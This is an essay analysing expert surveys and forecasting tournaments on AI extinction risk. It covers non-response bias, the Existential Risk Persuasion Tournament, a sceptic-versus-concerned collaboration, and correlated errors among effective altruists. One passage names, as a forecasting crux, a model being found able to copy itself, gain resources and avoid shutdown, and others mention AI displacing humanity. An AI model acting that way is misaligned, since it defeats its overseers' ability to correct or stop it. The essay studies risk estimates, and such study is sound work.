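Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised how the 2023 survey framed its questions about extinction. The article linked this framing to effective altruism, whose critics think that a preoccupation with speculative dangers distracts from present ones, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Grace replied to critics in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which defends the survey's methods, that half of the respondents were asked about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before they saw any mention of extinction. Researchers were very concerned about these risks. For example, 86% thought that the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern.

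In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London asked researchers in over 90 countries a much more open question, "What worries you most about AI?" The team's article for Responsible AI UK, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, argues that the existential threat is not their main worry. According to Tech Brew (2025), 54% of the 4,260 respondents thought AI had more benefits than risks, 33% thought the two were roughly equal and 9% thought there were more risks.

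The same researcher could easily have given both sets of answers, though people often cite these two surveys against each other. Few homeowners would name fire as their biggest worry about their house, yet most insure against it. A researcher can likewise put the chance of extinction at 5%, worry mostly about misinformation and expect AI to do more good than harm. The London survey is good evidence that extinction isn't most researchers' main concern, but it provides little information about how likely they think it is.

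The estimates may also depend heavily on the survey's format. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates saw the odds of some rare events, such as being killed by lightning, before estimating the risk of extinction from AI. Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. AI Impacts doubts that this would happen with AI researchers, who are used to numbers. It adds that respondents who have thought a lot about the subject have presumably met other examples of rare events, yet they give slightly higher estimates. That reply is reasonable, but it would be easy to test by running the same experiment on AI researchers.

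### Who answers

The Harvard poll shows how much a sample can matter. Its organisers took their question, with a small addition, from the AI Impacts survey. Before the event, the audience's median answer was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among AI researchers. The poll's report attributes the difference partly to self-selection, along with the change in wording, the use of ranges instead of exact numbers and two years of rapid progress in AI. Self-selection can also affect surveys of experts, in a milder and less visible form.

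Some surveys select for concern through their eligibility rules. In June 2026, a Delphi study collected the views of 272 people, all of whom had to have already worked on AI risk. In a Delphi study, experts give their opinions over several rounds and see one another's answers in between. The eligibility rule keeps out people who know nothing about the subject, but also everyone who looked into it, decided there was nothing to worry about and moved on.

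When the invitation goes to a broad group, the danger is non-response bias. In Field's survey, 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 90% of the people invited didn't reply. If every one of them would have disagreed, the true share is 10% of 77%, or 7.7%. If every one of them would have agreed, it is 7.7% plus 90%, or 97.7%. In general:

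The lowest possible share among everyone invited to the survey is the response rate multiplied by the share among respondents. The highest is that figure plus the percentage who did not respond.

The same calculation gives very wide ranges for the larger surveys as well. (AI Impacts puts the London survey's response rate at 4%.)

| Survey | Response rate | Result among respondents | Possible range in the whole group |
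|---|---|---|---|
| Field | 10% | 77% say researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 7.7% to 97.7% |
| Grace and colleagues | 15% | 58% give extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance | 8.7% to 93.7% |
| University College London | 4% | 54% see more benefits than risks | 2.2% to 98.2% |

The London survey had the most respondents and the widest range. A larger sample reduces random error but doesn't account for the opinions of people who never reply.

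These ranges are worst cases, and the truth is very unlikely to be near either end. A more helpful question is how much more likely one side would have to be to reply for a result to be overturned. In Field's survey, about 3.3 people agreed for each one who didn't, so for the whole group to be evenly split, those who agreed must have been 3.3 times as likely to reply. That is a big difference, but not an absurd one, because Field's consent form said that the questions were about AI safety and that people might have to read about an AI threat. Anyone bored by the topic could leave at that point. Field acknowledges the problem and tries to reduce it by reporting academics, industry and safety researchers separately. This stops an excess of safety researchers from distorting the other groups' results, but it can't help if the academics who replied were unusually worried.

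The exact median in the AI Impacts survey is more sensitive to response bias than Field's result. If researchers who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance were only 1.4 times as likely to reply as the others, they would make up half of those invited, and any stronger bias would push the true median below 5%. The finding that a substantial minority is worried is much more robust. Among respondents, 38% gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance. For the true share to be as low as 10%, those people would have to be about 5.5 times as likely to reply as the others.

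### Testing for non-response bias

AI Impacts has done more than the other surveyors to find out how large the bias is. It kept the invitation vague, describing the topic in 2023 as "the future of AI progress", so that most people wouldn't know they would be asked about extinction, though some may have guessed from the organisers' names. In 2022 Grace sent invitations with different logos, including that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and each version got a response rate of 8% or 9% before reminders. She was mostly trying to raise the response rate and changed other things at the same time, so this is suggestive at best.

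About 95% of those who answered at least one question finished the survey, and on average 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. Grace calculated that even if the least worried 5% had dropped out and another 5% had skipped the question, the median would still be 5%. However, this only accounts for people who started answering. Around 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any, and most of the people invited never looked at them.

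AI Impacts also looked up the backgrounds of many people who hadn't replied. Women were about 66% as likely to take part as researchers in general, and those who did tended to expect less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. But only about a tenth of the researchers were women, so this can't have changed the results much. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were 84% as likely to take part, and those who did gave higher estimates of the risk, so their lower response rate made the survey understate researchers' concern. Among people of the same sex and background, those who are worried may still be more likely to reply, and these comparisons can't detect that.

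The best check is to break down the answers by how much thought people said they had given the subject. Risk specialists probably were more likely to reply, and a handful of people wrote in to make sure their safety-minded colleagues had been invited. But only 10.3% of respondents said the subject had been a particular interest of theirs, so roughly that share at most were specialists. Among those who had at most discussed it a few times, the median was still 5%. Someone who has barely thought about AI risk is unlikely to have taken a survey because of it, especially when the invitation didn't mention it and respondents were offered $50.

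This rules out the simplest version of the complaint, that risk specialists produced the 5% figure, but respondents may still have selected themselves in a subtler way. People who spend fifteen minutes answering questions about the future of AI may think AI will matter more than their colleagues do, and so may expect both greater benefits and greater dangers from it, even if they have never thought much about extinction.

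In 2024 AI Impacts included a link that let people say why they didn't want to take part in its survey. Only 12 people used it, and two gave reasons connected with their opinions, saying they didn't want to help campaigns to slow AI down, or to draw attention to long-term risks at the expense of problems in society today. Such people are probably less worried about extinction than average, so their absence would make the results show more concern. But 12 responses are far too few to show how common such people are, and someone who says they have no time might have found some if they had been more worried.

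Grace runs the survey she is defending, and the London survey she criticizes is a rival. She says the London team reported no attempt to measure non-response bias and apparently excluded 20% of completed surveys. Her own project has links to the AI safety community, although she says funding for this kind of work has been easy to find and gives her little reason to please anyone. She describes the checks in enough detail for readers to judge most of them without relying on her good faith.

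She also suggests paying some researchers far more than $50 to respond, a better test that nobody has yet run. For example, AI Impacts could choose 300 non-respondents at random and offer them $500 each. If 70% accepted, this would cost about $105,000, roughly what the project paid out in rewards in 2023. People whose opinions were still unknown would then represent about 26% of everyone invited instead of 85%, and the worst-case range would shrink accordingly, though the smaller sample would add some random error. If the 210 new respondents gave a median close to 5%, it would be hard to keep attributing the original result to who had replied.

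## What happened when worried specialists and sceptical forecasters were tested against each other?

A survey like AI Impacts' takes a few minutes, and nobody has to defend an answer. In 2022 a team that included the economist Ezra Karger and the psychologist Philip Tetlock ran a more demanding exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They paid specialists and superforecasters to spend months estimating the chance of human extinction, explaining their estimates and trying to change one another's minds. Hardly anyone changed their mind. In 2023 the team put a smaller group through eight weeks of discussion about AI alone, with much the same result. Some of the tournament's short-term questions have since been resolved, so we can also compare how well the two groups predicted AI progress.

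### How the tournament worked

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants, of whom 80 were superforecasters and 89 were specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or other dangers. Karger described its four stages to Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*:

1. Each person made forecasts without seeing anyone else's.
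2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters, specialists joined teams of specialists, and everyone could revise their forecasts.
3. The organisers merged these teams so that the two kinds of people had to work together, and asked for revisions again.
4. Each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise a last time.

All participants estimated the risk of extinction from several causes by 2030, 2050 and 2100. They also answered some shorter-term questions, such as how much the most expensive AI experiment would cost. They wrote down their reasons at every stage, producing more than five million words in total.

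The organisers offered each participant between $2,000 and $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy, and asked for at least three hours a week. But accuracy about extinction is hard to reward. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to the subject because feedback comes so slowly. So on long-range questions the organisers asked people to predict other participants' forecasts, and paid bonuses to those who did this well and also wrote persuasive explanations.

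These were the median estimates:

| Outcome by 2100 | Specialists | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 |
| Nuclear war causes human extinction | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7.4 |
| Humans go extinct from any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| At least a tenth of humanity dies within five years, from any cause | 20% | 9% | 2.2 |

(In the first two rows, the specialists are those who worked on that particular danger.)

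The superforecasters were sceptical only in comparison with the specialists. They thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or 100 new researchers, among the dangers, both groups gave AI the largest share.

### The specialists' ties to effective altruism

About 42% of the specialists and 9% of the superforecasters said they had attended an effective altruism meetup. The tournament's report acknowledges that the sample drew heavily on the movement. This is partly because the organisers advertised among effective altruists for people who had studied existential risk "formally or informally". The notice carried an endorsement from William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders. A staff member at Open Philanthropy, a large funder with close ties to effective altruism, also endorsed it, adding that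 Open Philanthropy was not paying for the tournament but that he expected to fund later work of the same kind.

Going to a meetup is a loose measure of belonging to a movement, because it counts people who went once out of curiosity and misses people who live on grants from effective altruist donors but never attend. The 42% also covers specialists of every kind, so the share among the AI specialists could have been higher or lower.

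If 42 of every 100 AI specialists had attended a meetup and those 42 gave the highest estimates, removing them would lower the median from the middle of the original ranking to about the 29th lowest estimate out of 100. The new median might be close to the superforecasters' 0.38% or well above it, depending on how spread out the estimates were. If attendees' estimates were no higher than other people's, removing them would not lower the median. Separate medians for attendees and non-attendees in each group would be much more informative than the attendance percentages alone.

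The nuclear estimates are weak evidence that effective altruism isn't the whole explanation. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the organisers' 2023 post releasing their results, notes that the two groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. That is true in percentage points, but the gaps are almost the same as ratios. Nuclear specialists gave 7.4 times the superforecasters' estimate, and AI specialists gave 7.9 times. If the gap on AI came mainly from ideas peculiar to the AI risk community, you wouldn't expect nuclear specialists to differ from superforecasters by nearly the same factor. However, only about ten nuclear specialists took part, and some of them may have been effective altruists themselves. The similar ratios fit the more general idea that people who specialise in a danger rate it higher than other people do,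 whether because they were worried when they started or because of what they learned.

People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates of the risks from biological and nuclear threats. Someone who exaggerated the risk from AI to justify a career in AI safety would have no such reason to exaggerate the risk from nuclear war, and work to prevent nuclear war competes with AI safety for the same donors. A general belief that civilisation is fragile would explain the pattern better.

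The estimates within each group weren't fully independent either. The briefing material on AI listed seven earlier forecasts and survey results, and four were exactly 5%. One participant, who put the risk at 22%, suspected that others had treated the highest published figures, around 10%, as the limit of respectable opinion. If so, the briefing may have lowered the estimates of very worried people as well as raised those of unworried people.

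### Did both sides just look for evidence that they were right?

Two ideal reasoners who start from the same assumptions and trust each other's honesty should end up agreeing, because each treats the other's opinion as evidence. The tournament's participants had about four months and a financial incentive to persuade each other, but they kept their original views.

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the peer-reviewed account of the tournament, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest that people searched for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, and did so more freely when they were less likely to be embarrassed by being proved wrong. Forecasters who are badly wrong about next year's AI systems will soon be found out, but they will be dead or retired by the time their forecasts for 2100 can be checked. The suggestion is close to Kunda's point that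 people hold back from convenient conclusions when they can't defend them to others.

Karger and colleagues offer two findings in support. People strongly concerned about AI risk gave particularly extreme long-range forecasts, but not particularly extreme short-range ones. They also overestimated how high other people's long-range estimates of AI risk would be.

The first finding is what you would expect if people judge less carefully when feedback is distant, but also if the proponents were reasoning well. A geologist who thinks a volcano will probably erupt this century may give the same forecast for next month as everybody else. Most people who fear extinction from AI fear systems that did not exist in 2022, so they had little reason to make unusual predictions about 2024. If you select proponents for their high long-range estimates of AI risk, their long-range forecasts are also bound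 to look extreme.

The second finding is a real mistake on the proponents' part, but perhaps an ordinary one. People generally overestimate how much others agree with them, so you would expect strong sceptics to underestimate everyone else's concern. The finding would show a bias peculiar to the worried only if their errors were larger than the sceptics'. The same tendency could explain why the people who were best at predicting other participants' estimates gave lower probabilities of catastrophe from every source. They might have had better judgement, but if the typical estimate were 1%, someone who also gave 1% could predict the crowd well just by assuming that everyone agreed with them, while someone at 20% would have to work out why most people didn't.

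The explanation also applies to both groups. A superforecaster who puts the risk at 0.38% won't be embarrassed by feedback this century either, and has a reputation for level-headedness to protect. So even if Karger and colleagues are right about why nobody moved, we can't infer from that which side's estimate was further from the truth.

An experiment could test whether people give extreme estimates because nobody will check them or because they expect extreme events. Organisers could tell a random half of the forecasters that a panel of critics would publicly grade their reasoning within a month. That half should give more moderate estimates if the lack of checking is the cause, but the grading shouldn't make much difference if they expect extreme events.

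### Fatigue and different starting points

Some participants had a more mundane explanation, that the tournament wore them out. In replies to the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, one recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics. Feedback from a dozen mostly anonymous teammates often took more than a week to arrive, and by then this participant had forgotten the original reasoning and had to rely on notes. Another said they had never seen a comment thread change anyone's mind about something so complicated, and kept wanting to set up a call. A third suspected that strong team identities had made both sides stubborn.

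The drop-out rates suggest that they weren't alone. About 51% of the specialists dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, for whom long forecasting contests were already a hobby. The drop-outs could have affected the estimates as well as the debate, since specialists who stay to the end of such a project may be unusually open to strange ideas. But the most active participants hardly changed their minds either, so tiredness can't be the main reason why so few minds changed.

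A better explanation is that the two groups started from different base rates. One participating superforecaster found that many of the others regarded recent progress in AI as the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments. For most of the field's history, human-level AI had seemed about 30 years away. Someone who starts from that history will see a new argument that AI will soon be dangerous as one more premature prediction.

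People who start with different estimates of a risk can respond correctly to the same evidence without their estimates getting closer. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk at 0.1% and a worried specialist puts it at 20%, and both then learn something that is twice as likely if AI is dangerous as if it isn't. Each should double the odds. The sceptic goes from 0.1% to about 0.2%, and the specialist goes from 20% (odds of 1 to 4) to 33% (2 to 4), so the gap between them grows from about 20 percentage points to about 33.

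The two sides may also have had little to teach each other. Most of the specialists had settled views before they arrived, and the superforecasters could already read the published surveys of AI researchers. If the arguments were mostly familiar, we shouldn't expect four months of repeating them to change either side's views much.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried specialists

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a follow-up that avoided many of these problems. It was an adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The 22 participants focused only on AI, had eight weeks, and talked by video as well as in writing.

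The organisers chose people who disagreed strongly. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists. The 11 concerned participants were all specialists, recruited through staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and through the wider effective altruism community. The concerned group's median estimate at the start was 25%, compared with 3% for extinction among the tournament's AI specialists, so they were probably much more worried than the typical specialist.

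| Median answer | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields of mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI does severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

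(An "existential catastrophe" meant extinction, or a collapse that left fewer than a million people, or an economy of under $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.)

The concerned group's estimate fell by five percentage points, but the discussions may not have caused much of the drop. Six members lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

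The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the concerned group, and both sides could summarise the other's arguments well. The sceptics still ended at 0.12%, which is evidence against the claim that people doubt the danger only because they haven't engaged with the case for it. However, the organisers had picked them for their strong disagreement, which presumably excluded most superforecasters whom the arguments might have persuaded. The project therefore shows that a person can study the arguments carefully without becoming worried, but it can't show how often careful study does make people worried.

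Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he saw no evidence that 1,000 hours would have brought agreement when 50 to 100 had not. But nobody has tried 1,000 hours, and specialists often spend far longer than that on the subject.

#### What they expected to see by 2030

The participants looked for "cruxes", events that could happen by 2030 and would change people's estimates. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar body would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap on average, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 for the pair of participants used in the calculation.

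The reason is partly arithmetical. If you are consistent, your estimate today must equal the average of the estimates you might hold later, weighted by how likely you think each is. Karger said that the sceptics gave the METR finding a probability of around 1%, and that it would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. So:

0.1% = (1% × 1%) + (99% × their estimate if it doesn't happen)

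That makes their estimate about 0.09% if there is no such finding. The sceptics were willing to become ten times as worried if there was one, but they were almost sure there wouldn't be. Averaging over likely futures makes them look less willing to change their minds than they were.

The two sides also wanted different evidence, so an experiment designed to settle one side's doubts would often not have persuaded the other. The questions most likely to change the concerned group's minds were mostly about whether researchers would learn to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The sceptics cared more about new lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power.

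Both groups also said they would find it very informative if their own peers changed their minds. The organisers thought this was mostly sensible, because when people whose reasoning you trust change their minds, they have probably seen something surprising. But if everyone in a group waits for the others, the group can ignore evidence that would have persuaded each member alone.

#### What they expected in the long run

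The long-run answers explain more of the disagreement. Both groups were nearly 90% confident that AI would outperform people at almost all economically useful mental work by 2100, and they gave fairly similar odds that AI would do severe harm within a thousand years. They disagreed mostly about when that harm would come, with the concerned group putting most of the risk before 2100 and the sceptics spreading it over the whole thousand years. Some sceptics objected to being called unconcerned, and one said that even a 1% risk was high.

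The agreement is looser than it looks, because "severe harm" included a halving of the population or a steep fall in well-being, as well as extinction. The longer period also doesn't fully explain why the sceptics' 30% estimate was so much higher than their 0.12% estimate of an existential catastrophe before 2100. If the 30% were spread evenly over a thousand years, about 2.3 percentage points would fall before 2100, roughly 19 times the 0.12% estimate. The sceptics must therefore think that the danger will arrive late in the period, or that most disasters will stop well short of ending civilisation.

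The discussions support both. Compared with the worried specialists, the sceptics expected AI to take much longer to go from matching people to far surpassing them. They also thought that fewer AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction, that killing everyone would be difficult even for an advanced AI, and that society would respond better to the danger.

These disagreements came from different views of how the world works. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. The concerned group was also more willing to trust arguments with many steps, which the sceptics considered a poor way to predict the future.

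Either group's worldview could itself be biased. People who join a community that admires long theoretical arguments could learn to trust such arguments, and people who have won forecasting contests for years could come to expect little dramatic change. Temperament may also matter, though neither group took a personality test. The sceptics spent more time on each question and met more of their deadlines, so the organisers wondered whether they were more conscientious. Some early readers of the report guessed that the concerned group was more open to new experience.

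### Who foresaw the progress of AI?

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025), the organisers compared the probabilities that each group had given to what actually happened. These are the results for AI:

| What happened | Specialists | Superforecasters |
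|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, but the specialists gave about two and a half times as much probability to what happened. The four results clearly weren't independent, because much the same advances produced all of them. If you treat them as a single surprise, they favour the specialists by something like 2.5 to 1, which is useful evidence but far from decisive. Multiplying the four ratios together would give about 65 to 1, but that would be valid only if the results were independent.

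The Olympiad question may also have favoured the specialists. Forecasters were asked in which year AI would win a gold medal, so the organisers could score the question in 2025 only because AI won early. If progress had been slow, the question would still be open and the superforecasters would not yet have received credit for their caution. Without this question, the averages are 30.0% for the specialists and 12.2% for the superforecasters, so the specialists still lead by nearly the same ratio.

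The specialists did worse on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50. It actually cost $7.50. The specialists also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million. In both fields the specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, but this made them more accurate only in AI. People who choose to work on a technology may generally expect a lot from it. If so, the AI specialists were more accurate partly because they were optimistic about a technology that happened to progress quickly.

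The two groups were almost equally accurate across all 38 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute found that both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, but that individual forecasters didn't beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend.

The organisers had hoped that short-range accuracy would show whose view of extinction to trust, but it had almost no correlation with people's estimates of long-range risk. This is only weak evidence against the idea that either worried people or sceptics are simply bad forecasters, because 38 questions, many of them about slow trends or rare events that didn't happen, measure a person's skill only roughly, and a rough measure can hide a real correlation.

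#### More recent forecasts

AI has improved a great deal since mid-2025. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. The leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic, and things they predicted within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

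Some of the misses were large. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and they had passed that by July. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one of those, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems.

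Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with roots in effective altruism, and had argued in early 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030. He is a sympathetic judge of people who expected fast progress, and he chose which forecasts to discuss. But he was also critical of his own forecasts. He had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September. He had also put the chance of AI solving a famous open problem by the end of 2027 at only 7%. Most of the figures he relies on are public, so a sceptic could repeat the exercise with a different selection of forecasts.

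Worried forecasters have also erred in the other direction. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, describes AI systems becoming superintelligent within about three years, with possibly catastrophic results. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario, checked it in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. The predicted pace was clearly too fast, though closer than most forecasts from the same period. The revenue forecast was too low. For the largest AI company, the forecast was $38 billion a year by September 2026, but Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

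### From progress to danger

Someone who expected AI to cure most diseases by 2030 would have done about as well on these questions as someone who expected it to kill everyone. Company leaders came closest in Todd's comparison, and they disagree among themselves about the danger. The argument from rapid progress to extinction needs further claims, such as that very capable systems will have harmful goals and that people will fail to stop them, and a score on a mathematics test is very little evidence about either.

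Still, progress is relevant to part of the disagreement, and a follow-up survey gives a rough idea of how large a part. In it, the tournament's superforecasters gave a median 0.225% chance of extinction from AI by 2100. When they were told to assume that human-level or similarly transformative AI would arrive by 2070, their median rose to about 1%. So by the group's own estimates, a superforecaster who became certain of such AI should think extinction more than four times as likely. That is still only about a third of the specialists' 3%, and the specialists would presumably raise their estimate too if they became certain of the same thing.

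Timing mattered even more in the 2023 collaboration, where the sceptics' low estimates relied heavily on the expectation that AI would take centuries to displace humanity as the main force in the world. Forecasters who underestimated how fast AI would progress over the last few years have some reason to doubt that expectation. Their error doesn't refute it, because the sceptics never denied that AI would become very capable this century. They doubted that the world would change as fast as the technology, and the early evidence on that point is more favourable to them. Most forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that they were right.

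We would learn more from tests of dangerous behaviour than from ordinary capability tests. Neither side in the collaboration thought higher scores on ordinary tests would change its mind much. But the sceptics said they would take real demonstrations of dangerous abilities seriously, even though theoretical arguments had not persuaded them. The concerned group said it would worry less if AI systems kept improving for years without showing such abilities.

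## Are effective altruists and rationalists too alike to count as independent judges?

Many of the people who think AI could end humanity know one another, have read the same authors and rely on the same few donors. In the 2022 tournament, about two in five specialists had been to an effective altruism meetup. Their agreement therefore counts for less than agreement among strangers. How much less depends on how similar their mistakes are, which is harder to find out than whether they have similar backgrounds and views.

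### Who they are

In 2024, 2,078 effective altruists answered their movement's regular survey, and 279 people filled in an unofficial census of LessWrong users.

| | Effective altruists | LessWrong users |
|---|---|---|
| Median age | 31 | 31 |
| Men | 69% | 81% |
| Women | 26% | 12% |
| White | 75% | 78% |
| Left or centre-left (for LessWrong, "liberal" or "social democrat") | 70% | 54% |
| Libertarian | 7% | 28% |
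| Right-leaning or conservative | 4.5% | 5% |
| Atheist, agnostic or non-religious | 86% | 89% |
| Consequentialist | 81% | 62% |

(Consequentialists think that the rightness of an action depends on its results. The effective altruists' figures for religion and consequentialism come from the movement's 2019 survey, and the religion figure is from a summary by Rethink Charity (2019). The LessWrong figure for white people leaves out Hispanics.)

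Both groups are highly educated. Almost 30% of the effective altruists who named a university had attended one of the world's top 25, and 70% of the LessWrong users had at least a bachelor's degree. More than half of the LessWrong users worked in or studied computing. The groups also overlap, since 57% of the LessWrong users considered themselves effective altruists at least to some extent.

The people who answered these surveys are probably keener than average, and nobody has a list of all effective altruists to compare them with. The LessWrong census had less than a tenth as many respondents as in 2016. Most respondents weren't AI risk specialists. Only 24% of the LessWrong users called themselves members of the AI alignment community, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and 47% said they were not members at all.

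Some of these similarities could hardly distort a forecast. About a quarter of the effective altruists are vegan, which is very unusual, but it's difficult to see how avoiding cheese would change someone's estimate of when AI will become dangerous. Age might matter more. Someone who was 31 in 2024 grew up after the field's big disappointments of the 1970s and 1980s, and could expect too much of AI for that reason. (In recent years, though, the forecasters who took those disappointments most seriously have done worse.)

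People's reading is probably a better guide to the mistakes they share than their age, sex or race. In the census, 55% of respondents had read at least about three quarters of the Sequences, a very long series of essays on reasoning by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks that advanced AI will very probably kill everyone. His Harry Potter novel about rationality had brought 22% of respondents to the site. If Yudkowsky made a subtle mistake about how intelligent machines would behave, many of his readers could have learned it from him.

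### What a hundred similar experts are worth

Averaging several experts' estimates of a quantity cancels out many of their individual mistakes, because some guess too high and others too low, but it doesn't cancel out a mistake they all make.

Statisticians measure this with the correlation between two experts' errors, usually written ρ (rho). It is 0 if one expert's error tells you nothing about the other's, and 1 if they always make the same error. If there are n equally accurate experts and every pair has the same correlation, their average is only as reliable as the average of this many fully independent experts:

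n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For 100 experts with a correlation of 0.3, that gives:

100 / (1 + 99 × 0.3) = 100 / 30.7 ≈ 3.3

The formula comes from setting two variances equal and solving for m, the number of independent experts. Variance measures how far an estimate tends to stray from the truth. If one expert's variance is V, the average of m independent experts has a variance of V/m, and the average of n correlated experts has a variance of V × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n.

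| Correlation between errors | 10 experts count as | 100 experts count as | 1,000 experts count as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.6 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Even a small correlation between experts' errors makes a big difference in a large group. If the correlation is ρ, the experts' average can never be more informative than 1/ρ independent opinions, however many experts you add. For a correlation of 0.1, that limit is 10. If the specialists' correlation were 0.3, four equally accurate outsiders whose errors were unrelated to anyone else's would deserve more weight than 100 specialists.

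It is a big assumption that outsiders are as accurate as specialists, because they usually know less. If their typical error were twice as large as a specialist's, each would count for a quarter as much, and you would need 13 of them to match the 100 specialists. So a sceptic can't use the formula to dismiss specialists in favour of just anyone who disagrees with them.

Nobody knows the real correlation for AI risk, and 0.3 is only an illustration. Measuring it directly requires knowing the right answers. The tournament's organisers could do this for the short-term questions that have been resolved, by checking whether effective altruists' errors were more like one another's than like other people's. The published results already suggest that correlated errors aren't limited to one community, because specialists and superforecasters have quite different backgrounds and both underestimated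 AI progress.

### How much of the field they supply

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* says that effective altruism "dominates the AI safety ecosystem", partly because the movement took an interest early. The movement's largest AI safety funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI. Donors close to the movement also fund much of new researchers' training. The article describes researchers, funders and company staff who share offices, houses and sometimes partners. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, so Transformer had no obvious reason to exaggerate these ties.

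There is no good count of how many specialists are effective altruists or rationalists. According to *Building the field of AI safety*, the number of people working full-time on reducing risks from advanced AI grew from a few dozen in 2017 to more than a thousand by 2025. This growth would make the field's agreement only slightly stronger evidence if the correlation between specialists' opinions stayed at 0.3, because going from 40 people to 1,000 would raise the number of independent opinions only from about 3.1 to 3.3.

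So where the newcomers come from matters more than how many there are. *Building the field of AI safety* attributes much of the growth to active recruitment and training. People who learn the subject from the same courses and mentors may well share their teachers' mistakes, which is less likely for people who arrive from elsewhere.

More people now enter AI safety from outside effective altruism and rationalism than used to. Naomi Saphra, a Harvard researcher who studies the inner workings of AI models, told Transformer that academics once viewed the field with the suspicion they'd have towards a religious recruiter. She now calls safety research a "super, super hot topic" among students. Applications to MATS, a leading training programme, rose about twentyfold in three years. But a student from an ordinary computer science department who then trains at MATS is somewhere between an insider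 and an outsider, and surveys rarely record enough career history to show how many people took that route.

### Working with people who agree

In 2020 the researcher Carla Zoe Cremer, who had spent several years around effective altruism, published *Objections to value alignment between effective altruists*. Effective altruists often say they want to hire or fund people who are "value-aligned". Cremer found no clear definition of the term but took it to mean sharing enough of the community's values, methods and priorities.

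In her account, this leads to error without anyone behaving badly. Effective altruists want to achieve as much as possible with limited resources, and people who already agree can work together quickly. So organisations choose like-minded staff, who later choose the next recruits and grant recipients. People who don't fit in leave or never join. Eventually nobody finds the alternatives plausible enough to fund a proper investigation, and assumptions persist because no one has recognised them as assumptions.

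The best statistic in her essay is that 81% of effective altruists in the movement's 2019 survey leaned towards consequentialism, compared with about 23% of professional philosophers. As she says, consequentialism may be right. A movement devoted to doing the most good also, unsurprisingly, attracts people who judge actions by their results. And someone who rejects consequentialism can still think that AI will probably kill everyone, so agreement about ethics doesn't show that people's forecasts share errors.

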